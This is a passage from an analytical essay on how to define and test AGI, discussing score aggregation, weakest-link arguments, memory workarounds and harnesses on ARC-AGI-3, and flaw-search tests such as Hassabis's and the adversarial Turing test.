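The amnesiac system from the paper's warning, perfect at nine abilities but with no long-term memory storage, scores 90 on the average and about 38 on this measure. That is an improvement for anyone who finds 90 absurd for such a system, but the measure is very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 1 out of 100, a change no user would notice, its overall score would rise from 24 to about 36. If its memory score rose to 30, its overall score would reach roughly 55, while the ordinary average would go from 58 to 61. Fourati simulates that last case and presents the large gain as a sign that fixing the weakest ability helps most. The gain also means that most of the gap between GPT-5's overall scores of 24 and 58 comes from its memory score.

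That would be acceptable if a zero always meant no ability at all, but in this scheme it can mean limited ability. GPT-5 received 0 for visual reasoning, yet Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark on which people average 88.9%. That is clearly worse than people, but it shows some spatial ability. The problem grows when Fourati applies geometric means inside each ability as well. Visual processing then falls from 40 to about 1, hearing from 60 to about 1, and on-the-spot reasoning from 70 to 19. Fourati takes these drops as evidence that even 24 is too generous. They could equally show that a rule based on multiplication needs better measurements than a scheme with so many all-or-nothing marks can supply.

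Fourati also argues that 24 is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, which were about 18% and 10% for two versions of the model. This is weak support because percentages on different tests aren't on the same scale. GPT-5.1, a close successor to GPT-5, scored 88% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and nobody would take that as evidence for an AGI score of 88.

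A second application of the method, to 17 benchmarks, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro the highest score, 67, among four models from late 2025. GPT-5.1's lowest result was 1%, on a set of exceptionally hard mathematics contest problems. The formula treats this as a severe weakness, although nearly every well-educated adult would also do badly on those problems. Penalising the lowest score makes sense only if a given score means the same thing on every test, for example "as good as a typical adult".

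### Is a mind only as strong as its weakest part?

*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its horsepower, and Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". Both comparisons imply that the lowest score sets the total, but the scheme averages the scores.

The comparison is right for tasks that fail if any one ability fails. Suppose a task has three independent steps that must all succeed, and a system manages them 95%, 95% and 10% of the time. It completes the task in about 9% of attempts. Perfecting the two strong steps raises that only to 10%, while bringing the weak one up to 50% raises it to 45%. Following a film is such a task because it takes sight, hearing and working memory together. So is any project that runs for weeks and depends on remembering what happened in the first week.

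Many tasks can be done well despite a weak ability, in some cases because they don't use it. Astra's poor memory didn't stop it from excelling at research-level mathematics. A mind with a poor memory can be superb at work finished in one sitting, unlike an engine with a broken fuel pump, which doesn't run at all.

In other tasks, one ability can make up for another. Khoja and Hiscott describe a well-known visual intelligence test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, on which the models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. Given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Their skill at reading made up for their poor vision, but this helps only if the system can write the descriptions itself, because otherwise a person is doing the visual part of the task.

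The strength of the weakest-part argument therefore depends on how many of the tasks that matter need all the abilities at once. The argument is strongest for someone who wants AGI to take over whole jobs, because a job involves many tasks over months, and a gap that is harmless in most of them will cause trouble in some. It is much weaker for someone who wants proofs or programs. Researchers also have few measurements of how much damage a given gap does in practice. Google DeepMind researchers expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks, and that a socially inept one will struggle with complicated dealings with people, but they acknowledge that experiments still have to demonstrate such links.

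### Why averages suit people better than machines

Intelligence tests for people also add up different abilities. Few users worry that a high total hides a complete lack of memory, and they have good reason not to, because human abilities are correlated. Psychologists measure the strength of this correlation by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. This combination, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation among people, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Someone with a high average is therefore unlikely to be very poor at any one ability, although it can happen, as it does in people with severe amnesia.

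Language models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's. Krakauer found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An average therefore seems a safer summary of ability for machines than for people.

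Part of the correlation arises because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the general factor shrank from 90% to 77%. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor there was largely a proxy for model size. Tests of people have no comparable complication, because people don't vary in size by a factor of a thousand as models do.

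The more serious problem is that a correlation *between models* cannot reveal a gap that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for memory storage. If every model scores 0 on an ability, the scores don't vary, so the ability drops out of the analysis without lowering the general factor. Two abilities can also be perfectly correlated while one is far above the human level and the other far below it. The benchmarks in these studies also overlap a good deal. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the 75% as a sign that many of them measure the same thing, and argues for testing more basic cognitive tasks. A model's scores can therefore predict its results on similar tests very well but still be a poor guide to abilities that nobody has tested.

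The correlation may also be weakening. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, Krakauer's general factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%. Krakauer reads this as specialisation but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. Another possible explanation is that once strong models all score close to the maximum on a test, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across tests.

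### A profile in place of a score

If no single number is satisfactory, one option is not to produce one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, takes this approach. Legg also worked on it, as did Morris, who led the work on "Levels of AGI". The framework divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two faculties that draw on all eight, problem solving and social cognition.

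The procedure is to assess each faculty with a wide range of unpublished tests, given under the same conditions to the system and to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those adults it outperforms. This solves the problem of yardsticks in the 17-benchmark exercise, because a score of 50 always means the median adult in the sample. The procedure is still more a plan than a set of results. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical systems and report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

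They set no pass mark for AGI, but they write that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They also describe a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant cognitive weakness. Together, these claims amount to the minimum rule with the median adult as the pass mark.

Most people would fail this test because it requires beating the median in every faculty, even though human abilities correlate. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to a general factor that explains 55% of the variance (within the usual human range), only one person in eleven would beat all ten medians. The rest would each have at least one "significant weakness". A lower pass mark, such as the level that nine adults in ten reach in each faculty, would pass many more people and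 still fail a system that remembered nothing.

### Where to draw the lines

Whoever draws up a profile must also decide what counts as one ability, and that decision can hide a gap as well as an average can. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as a single faculty that includes both knowledge of the world and memory for particular events. A language model with encyclopaedic knowledge but no memory of yesterday might therefore get a respectable overall result for memory, depending on how the examiners combined the memory tests. Its inability to retain new knowledge and skills could still show up under learning, which is a separate faculty.

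*A Definition of AGI* counts working memory, memory storage and memory retrieval as three of its ten equally weighted abilities, so memory makes up 30% of the total. With equal weights, a system's score depends on how the abilities are divided. Merging the three memory abilities into one, and weighting the resulting eight equally, would raise GPT-5's average from 57 to about 65. Dropping speed from the original ten would raise it to 60. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

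The weights inside each ability are harder to defend. Planning gets 1% of the total, the same as musical judgement, while the quality of a system's synthesised voice gets 3%. Fourati calls the low weight for adaptation and planning debatable, and it is hard to think of a job outside voice acting where a pleasant voice matters three times as much as planning. *A Definition of AGI* says that other weightings could be reasonable and that the ten abilities have equal weights to prioritise breadth.

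Using only the lowest score removes the need to weight abilities, but the result still depends on how the abilities are divided. Merging the three memory abilities into one raises GPT-5's lowest score from 0 to about 27, even though the model's memory has not improved.

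## Whether getting round a weakness counts as removing it

A language model with no lasting memory can still answer a question about yesterday's conversation if someone includes that conversation in the prompt. Even so, *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area makes up for a severe weakness in another, and argues that they can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". If that is right, counting a workaround as removing the weakness would classify some systems as general when they only look general.

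### Long contexts and search

One of the paper's two examples is using a long context in place of long-term memory. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's messages, any documents and the model's own earlier output. It can be large enough to hold an entire codebase. A chatbot can seem to remember a long project because the software supplies the record again at every session, but the model itself hasn't changed. Once the record leaves the window, the model loses everything it seemed to have learned from it.

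This method gets expensive. Suppose a project adds 50,000 tokens of text a day and the model rereads the whole record every morning. After $D$ days it has read

$$50{,}000\,(1+2+\dots+D)=25{,}000\,D(D+1)$$

tokens. After 30 days that comes to about 23 million, although the record itself contains only 1.5 million. The standard design also compares every token with every earlier one, so reading the record on day 30 takes about 900 times as many comparisons as on day 1. Engineers can cut the bill by storing intermediate results or skipping most of the comparisons. But *A Definition of AGI* also warns that a very long context can overload the model's attention, and concludes that the method breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. It suggests a memory module that would keep adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set during training) as new experience came in.

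The other example is using search in place of reliable recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks for relevant passages on the web or in a database and adds them to the context before the model answers. This reduces hallucinations, but it adds a step and makes answers depend on what the search turns up. According to the paper, search also hides two gaps. The model can't reliably get at knowledge already in its weights, and it has no store of its own experiences that grows over time.

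A client might mention in the first week of a project that she never signs contracts that renew automatically. If an AI assistant drafts her contract two weeks later, a search for "automatic renewal" would find her remark, but nothing in particular would prompt the assistant to run one. A human colleague would probably remember the conversation while typing the clause. The workaround can fairly be called "brittle" because it fails without warning when the record outgrows the context window or the system doesn't run the right search.

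### Notebooks and calculators

A critic on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, objected to testing memory with external tools switched off. The critic wrote that GPT-5's score of zero under that condition surprised only the test's designers. The critic also asked why chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, did not count as a contortion. It uses a model's skill with language to compensate for weaknesses in its logic, and GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that allowed it. Expense can't be what separates a workaround from a real ability, because the training that gives a model all its abilities is also hugely expensive.

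These are good objections to the line the paper draws, but switching tools off can still help locate a weakness in a model. A doctor who wants to know whether a leg has healed asks the patient to put down the crutches, though this doesn't show whether the patient can get to work with them. Similarly, a definition of AGI that relies on tests without tools may underrate what the whole system can do.

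People constantly rely on tools, and nobody thinks accountants less intelligent for not doing a year's accounts in their heads. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers took this idea much further in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily, and trusting what he finds there.

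If they are right, taking away a model's notes before a memory test is like taking away Otto's notebook. But their argument supports a workaround only where it does the same job as the ability it replaces. A notebook substitutes well for remembering an address but poorly for remembering how to play the violin. It also matters that Otto keeps the notebook himself. If a carer worked out each morning what he would need that day and wrote it on a card, the carer would be doing much of the remembering.

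An employer doesn't need to know whether the address in Otto's notebook is part of his mind, only whether he reaches the museum.

### One model, two scores

The games of ARC-AGI-3 clearly show how much the software around a model, called a harness, can matter. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model in two harnesses. The "Standard" harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model carry notes forward, but the model has to decide what to write down. The "Provider Adapter" uses features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a shorter version.

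| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
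| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, so the complaint about inefficiency doesn't apply to this workaround. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize figures for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, of 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

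These percentages measure efficiency as well as completion. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the median player who finished it. ARC Prize confirms that Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize tested Astra on a semi-private set, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but even 62.7% doesn't look like a blatant failure by human standards.

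OpenAI's article, published five weeks before Astra's release, explains why the harness made so much difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

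The adapter made Astra's near-perfect score possible, but most of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol must come from the models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and still scored only 38.3%, on public games that seem to be easier for it than the semi-private ones. Constantin's headline therefore goes too far in crediting Astra's score to the harness instead of the model.

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the support its maker designed for it. Both are worth knowing, but the adapter comes closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Discarding a model's reasoning is rather like replacing a chess player after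 each move with someone equally good who gets only a few notes.

A defender of the standard harness might reply that a system that can write notes could write down everything it is about to lose. Astra's 36-point shortfall at maximum effort may therefore be partly due to what it left out of its notes.

### What Astra made for itself

Astra's notes were nevertheless unusual. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for the games, recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which plans it had not finished. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. In another, it used a single line to record the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but less precisely. Marcus, who has campaigned for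 years for AI that builds explicit symbolic models of the world, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" in his first reaction to Astra.

Astra built more when it could run code, in an experimental harness called PRO-LONG. It wrote programs to read the board, simulate the game, search for moves and plan. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added one for combat when it met the guards, one for guards on patrol, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with people's results, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Other developers have seen the same behaviour. Strands Agents, which makes a general toolkit for building AI agents, reports that its agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games.

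None of this proves that Astra recognised a weakness and set out to repair it. It may have written programs only because training had rewarded doing so. But nobody had told it the rules of the maze, so nobody could have written the patrol program for it in advance.

### Who found the way round

Workarounds differ in who devised them and how widely they apply. Engineers can build one for a particular task, or build one into a product so that it applies to every task. The system can also devise its own after running into something it can't do.

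A workaround for one task is little evidence that a system is general. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The engineers had solved part of the problem, and their solution did not transfer. Cases like this should fail the workaround standard, because the system would need the engineers again for the next new task.

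Some harnesses are harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Two Claude models reached 99% on the public games without any change to their weights, although the procedure reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. The engineers supplied the method, and the models used it to work out each game. NVIDIA (2026) likewise raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with an agent system it calls general-purpose. Whether such a harness counts as removing a weakness should depend on how well it works, unchanged, on tasks its builders did not have in mind, which a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show.

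Chollet makes a similar distinction for the benchmark itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction qualify because OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent.

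The workaround standard should also accept built-in features of this kind. The standard is whether the system still has the shortcoming as people use it, and a feature that is always on is as much a part of that system as the weights are. Rejecting the feature because engineers added it would also mean rejecting the rest of the model, which engineers built too, and most human abilities, which came from evolution and schooling. But the feature has to make up for the particular shortcoming. A search tool that finds facts but not last month's conversations compensates for poor recall of facts, but not for the inability to remember past conversations.

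A built-in feature can't show how the system would cope with a weakness its makers had missed. An idea from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, helps here. He takes AGI to mean being able to figure out things one does not yet know how to do, rather than already knowing how to do a lot of things. The idea doesn't depend on how much of this ability is required, though a critic complains that Byrnes asks for it at the level of a human genius. An ordinary person who can't remember a shopping list writes it down, and someone who moves to a country with an unfamiliar alphabet finds ways to manage before learning to read it.

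By Byrnes's test, a workaround the system devises is much better evidence of generality than one engineers supply. Any list of abilities is incomplete, and a system that reliably finds its own ways round its weaknesses will probably get round some that nobody has listed. Astra's maze programs are a small example. So the workaround standard should accept self-made solutions, as long as the system can produce them in ordinary use without a person pointing out the problem each time.

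That last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a system has to notice that something is wrong before it can look for a way round it. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. A model that misreads a request and doesn't detect the mistake has no reason to look for a remedy, however good it is at writing tools.

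Byrnes's idea also supports the case for forgetful systems less than it might seem to. Figuring something out is of limited use if the system must do it again the next day. For any task longer than one session, the system has to keep what it has found.

### A month of notes

Imagine an assistant that helps someone organise a conference over 20 working days. It starts each day with no memory of the day before, but the harness shows it a file of its own notes and lets it open older files.

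On the second day the organiser mentions that the main speaker uses a wheelchair. On the eighth, the venue moves the event to a hall that seats 160 people instead of 200. Every Friday the assistant writes to the sponsors. After the first letter, the organiser tells it the tone was too gushing and cuts the text by half.

Each of these events tests the notes differently. When the assistant orders the stage on day 18, it should ask for a ramp without a reminder, which requires it to have written down a passing remark and to see that the remark matters for the order. It should stop selling tickets at 160, which requires it to have replaced the old figure everywhere it appeared. Its fourth letter should need much less editing than its first, which requires it to have become better at writing them and not just stored a fact.

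A detail is useful only if the assistant records it, finds it again and applies it correctly. If those steps succeed 95%, 90% and 95% of the time, and failures at each step are independent, the assistant uses about 81% of the details correctly. Out of 40 details that matter, it mishandles seven or eight on average. Rewriting the notes can lose more details. If the assistant condenses its file every evening and each detail has a 98% chance of surviving each time, only about two-thirds of the details from the first day remain after 20 rounds.

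Human assistants forget things too, so it is fair to compare the AI with a competent person who is new to the job and can keep a notebook. The AI's notes are good enough if, over several such projects, it makes no more memory mistakes than that person would and the organiser spends no more time reminding it. If the organiser keeps having to repeat things, the notes have failed and the AI has a blatant shortcoming, since practically any adult assistant would remember the wheelchair.

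In a further trial, a second copy of the assistant could do the same work with the complete record of the month in its context, if the record fits. If this copy orders the ramp and the one with notes doesn't, the notes are at fault. If neither orders it, the problem is judgement, and better notes won't solve it.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 give some reason for optimism, because they suggest that notes can carry a good deal of learning from one context to the next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn a game only through their context and their own files. They record the rules they have confirmed, the guesses they have ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. These files remain available when the context window fills up and a new one begins. The system ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56%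 on a public leaderboard.

But nine hours is much shorter than a month, and mistakes in notes show up sooner in games than in conference planning. ARC Prize itself cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. A player who writes down a wrong rule usually discovers the mistake within a few moves, but if an assistant fails to write down that the speaker uses a wheelchair, the omission causes no visible problem until the speaker arrives. The assistant has to judge on the second day what will matter on the eighteenth, and the games don't test that over such a long period.

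The sponsors' letters are harder still. The assistant can easily save "shorter and less gushing" in a file, and may need nothing more. But over a month, a person would also get a sense of which sponsors like a joke and which ones need chasing, and might struggle to put it into words. The assistant hasn't learned how to write the letters if the organiser still has to cut the fourth one by half, even though it reads its note every Friday.

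## Testing by searching for obvious flaws

If a blatant shortcoming rules out AGI, one way to test a system is to search for one. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, described this test in a May 2025 interview at Google's developer conference. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that people can find "some obvious flaw" in today's chatbots within a few minutes, such as a school mathematics problem they can't solve or a simple game they can't play. He says a team of experts should need "a couple of months" to find such a flaw in an AGI.

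In the same answer, Hassabis set a more ambitious requirement, that an AGI show the range of what the best humans in history have done. He named Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie, since the same kind of brain produced all their work. He treated matching a typical person as a separate milestone. A system could therefore have no flaws that the experts can find and still not be AGI in his sense. *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025), an Axios report on the same interview, defined AGI much more leniently, as AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities.

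Hassabis has often discussed consistency, but some of his wordings are stricter than others. According to The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said on a Google podcast for developers that an average person shouldn't be able to find "a trivial flaw" so easily. By that standard, an AGI could still have plenty of flaws that only specialists would notice. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that simple mistakes in counting and school mathematics "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system", which means that a single repeatable mistake of this kind would be enough to disqualify a system. The two-month search by experts falls somewhere between these standards in strictness.

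NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that Demis Hassabis told an AI summit that AI lacks consistency, continual learning and long-term planning. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years.

### From a remark to a procedure

Hassabis gave no rules for the search, but some are easy to supply. For example, ten specialists could have two months to search one version of a model for flaws. They would report a flaw when the model fails most of the new variants they try of a task that 95% of ordinary adults can do. The result would be the number of hours they needed to find the first flaw.

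Ten people working forty hours a week for eight weeks spend 3,200 hours searching, about 38,000 times as long as one person who searches for five minutes. The real difference is larger because specialists know where to look. Someone who knows that models receive text in chunks, and may not have access to individual letters, will try spelling questions right away, while an ordinary user might go for weeks without asking one. Specialists will also find failures that ordinary users would never run into. Those failures aren't blatant in the sense used here, so counting them makes the test harder to pass than the strict standard requires.

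The search also needs a time limit. In Information Age, Walsh bet that somebody would find a trivial task that Astra could not do, but he set no deadline, so no result could have made him lose.

The result of such a search depends at least as much on what counts as a flaw as on who is looking. In November 2026 Hassabis's own company released *Humanity's First Exam*, which repeats simple everyday questions in several variants. According to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), the best of the 18 models solved nearly every family of tasks at least once, but none was right every time. All 18 models therefore fail if a single wrong answer counts as a flaw, but the best ones have very few flaws if only tasks they never get right count. Neither rule is fair. A person who answers easy questions correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance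 of getting a thousand right in a row. It is better to compare the models' error rates with those of people who answer the same questions equally often.

In a podcast recorded at the end of 2025 and transcribed in Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, Hassabis said that today's odd failures have different causes and that "each one of those can be fixed", after which we can see what is left. Repairing flaws is sensible engineering, but it complicates a test. If the developer may repair the model and retry without limit, the searchers may run out of ideas while flaws remain. If the developer may not repair anything, the result applies only to a version that customers will soon stop using.

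A compromise would allow repairs but bring in a new team of searchers for each round. A repair that removed a general weakness should make the next flaw harder to find. If the developer had only trained the model on the reported examples, the new team would probably take about as long to find a flaw as the old one did.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

Chollet stated in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is "simply impossible" to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI", and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) repeats this criterion. Designers have now three times built a large set of new tasks, checked that people can do them, and measured how far behind the machines are, rather than looking for a flaw in one model.

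ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialised knowledge. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text hardly helped. The best competition entry did not reach 53.5% until 2024, when it did so by continuing to train a model on the examples in each puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, then made the breakthrough among commercial models.

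ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid but requires more steps of reasoning. More than 400 members of the public tried the tasks, and the designers kept those that at least two people had solved. A forum post from that spring, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives the average human score as 60%. By the end of the year Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31%, or 54% with outside software that repeatedly refined its answers. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

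ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, came out in March 2026. Its 135 games were selected from 414 candidates made by an in-house game studio.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Time a person needs | about 30 seconds a task | about 5 minutes a task | about 8 minutes a game |
| Human result | 97% and 98% (two testers) | 60% on average | 42% of attempts at the public games completed |
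| Early AI score | about 20% (2020) | 3% (April 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Later AI score | 53.5% (2024 competition) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the harness (November 2026) |

The first test lasted about five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months if one counts Astra's near-perfect run in September.

### How the games compare machines with people

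The score in ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, its score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap that limits the credit for beating people by a wide margin. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes one fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, in three times the human number of actions, would score about 0.7%. The scores below 1% in March were therefore compatible with some success on the opening levels, which the designers made easy on purpose.

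The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice by that player could set an unreasonably high standard, so the foundation switched to the median player among those who finished the level. It also raised the cap, and the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores. On average, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the new baseline. ARC Prize admits it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to complete the games.

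The foundation has published people's results on each of its 25 public games. Players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. In 15 of the 25 games, most of the people who tried did not finish. The foundation says it chose the public games to be easier than the private ones.

Some of these people could surely have done better. The median unsuccessful attempt across the whole study lasted about six of the twenty minutes allowed, so many players gave up early, and the reward for finishing a game was only $5. Even so, failing a game that most people abandon is not a blatant shortcoming, but scoring near zero across all the games is, because the people who tried them completed many.

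### Ten tasks fixed in advance

Marcus and Brundage drew up their list at the end of 2024 and cannot change it to suit a later model. Four of the ten tasks call for everyday understanding: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Three resemble skilled work: writing legal briefs with no made-up cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

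A system must succeed at eight of the tasks to pass, and only seven are easier than prize-winning work. Nearly everyone alive would therefore fail, because passing requires at least one achievement that would make a human famous.

A fixed list prevents a sceptic from adding an eleventh task, but people can still argue about whether the ten have been completed. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 efficiently. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI also used Astra to formalise and verify a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, after a stronger internal OpenAI model had found the proof. These achievements probably don't complete the tasks about video games and proofs, because ARC-AGI-3 consists of small grid games and the proof task covers the mathematical literature in general. But they are close enough that two fair-minded judges could disagree.

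### The adversarial Turing test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judge has more time and is told to expose the machine with difficult questions. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a two-hour version in one of its definitions of general AI. GPT-4.5 has passed for human in ordinary conversation, but that is weak evidence of how a model would fare against such a judge.

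This arrangement has an advantage over Hassabis's search because it compares the machine with a person, who has failings too. If neither can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally, the judge learns nothing from asking them to. But a machine that can do it instantly reveals that it is a machine, so it has to hide its strengths to pass, which a test for shortcomings shouldn't require. The judges could solve this problem by reporting only what the machine does worse than the person.

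Nobody had done most of this kind of testing on Astra when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's comparison, dated 10 September 2026, sets Astra's results beside tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. Its only evidence on Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models. It also covers the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which a system has to do jobs that people are paid for. A language model without a robot body can't attempt the Coffee Test.

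The AGI Society says that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The missing results count neither for nor against Astra, so they are a reason to distrust confident verdicts either way. A low score doesn't always reveal an obvious flaw, either. Astra got 57.2% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, but most people would do far worse.

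### What an unsuccessful search proves

Under the strict standard one confirmed flaw is enough to refute the claim that a system is AGI, while no finite number of passed tests can establish it. How much does a long search without a result tell us? If searchers find flaws at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, their chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$P=e^{-\lambda T}$$

This probability falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3. If the ten specialists find nothing in 3,200 hours, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 3,200, or about one flaw per 1,070 hours of searching. At that upper limit, ten million members of the public using the system for an hour each would encounter flaws more than 9,000 times.

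Ordinary users don't look as hard as specialists, so the true number could be much lower. It could also be higher, because ten specialists with similar training tend to overlook the same things, and the public asks for things that no specialist would think of. A search that finds no obvious flaws supports the claim that they have become rare, but doesn't show that there are none.

Hassabis requires only that flaws be rare, since he assumes that the experts will eventually find one. This makes his criterion possible to meet and to check, but a system could pass with a blatant shortcoming that the experts happened to miss for two months. The strict standard describes the system itself, and Hassabis's search can only estimate whether the system meets it.

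### Have the goalposts moved?

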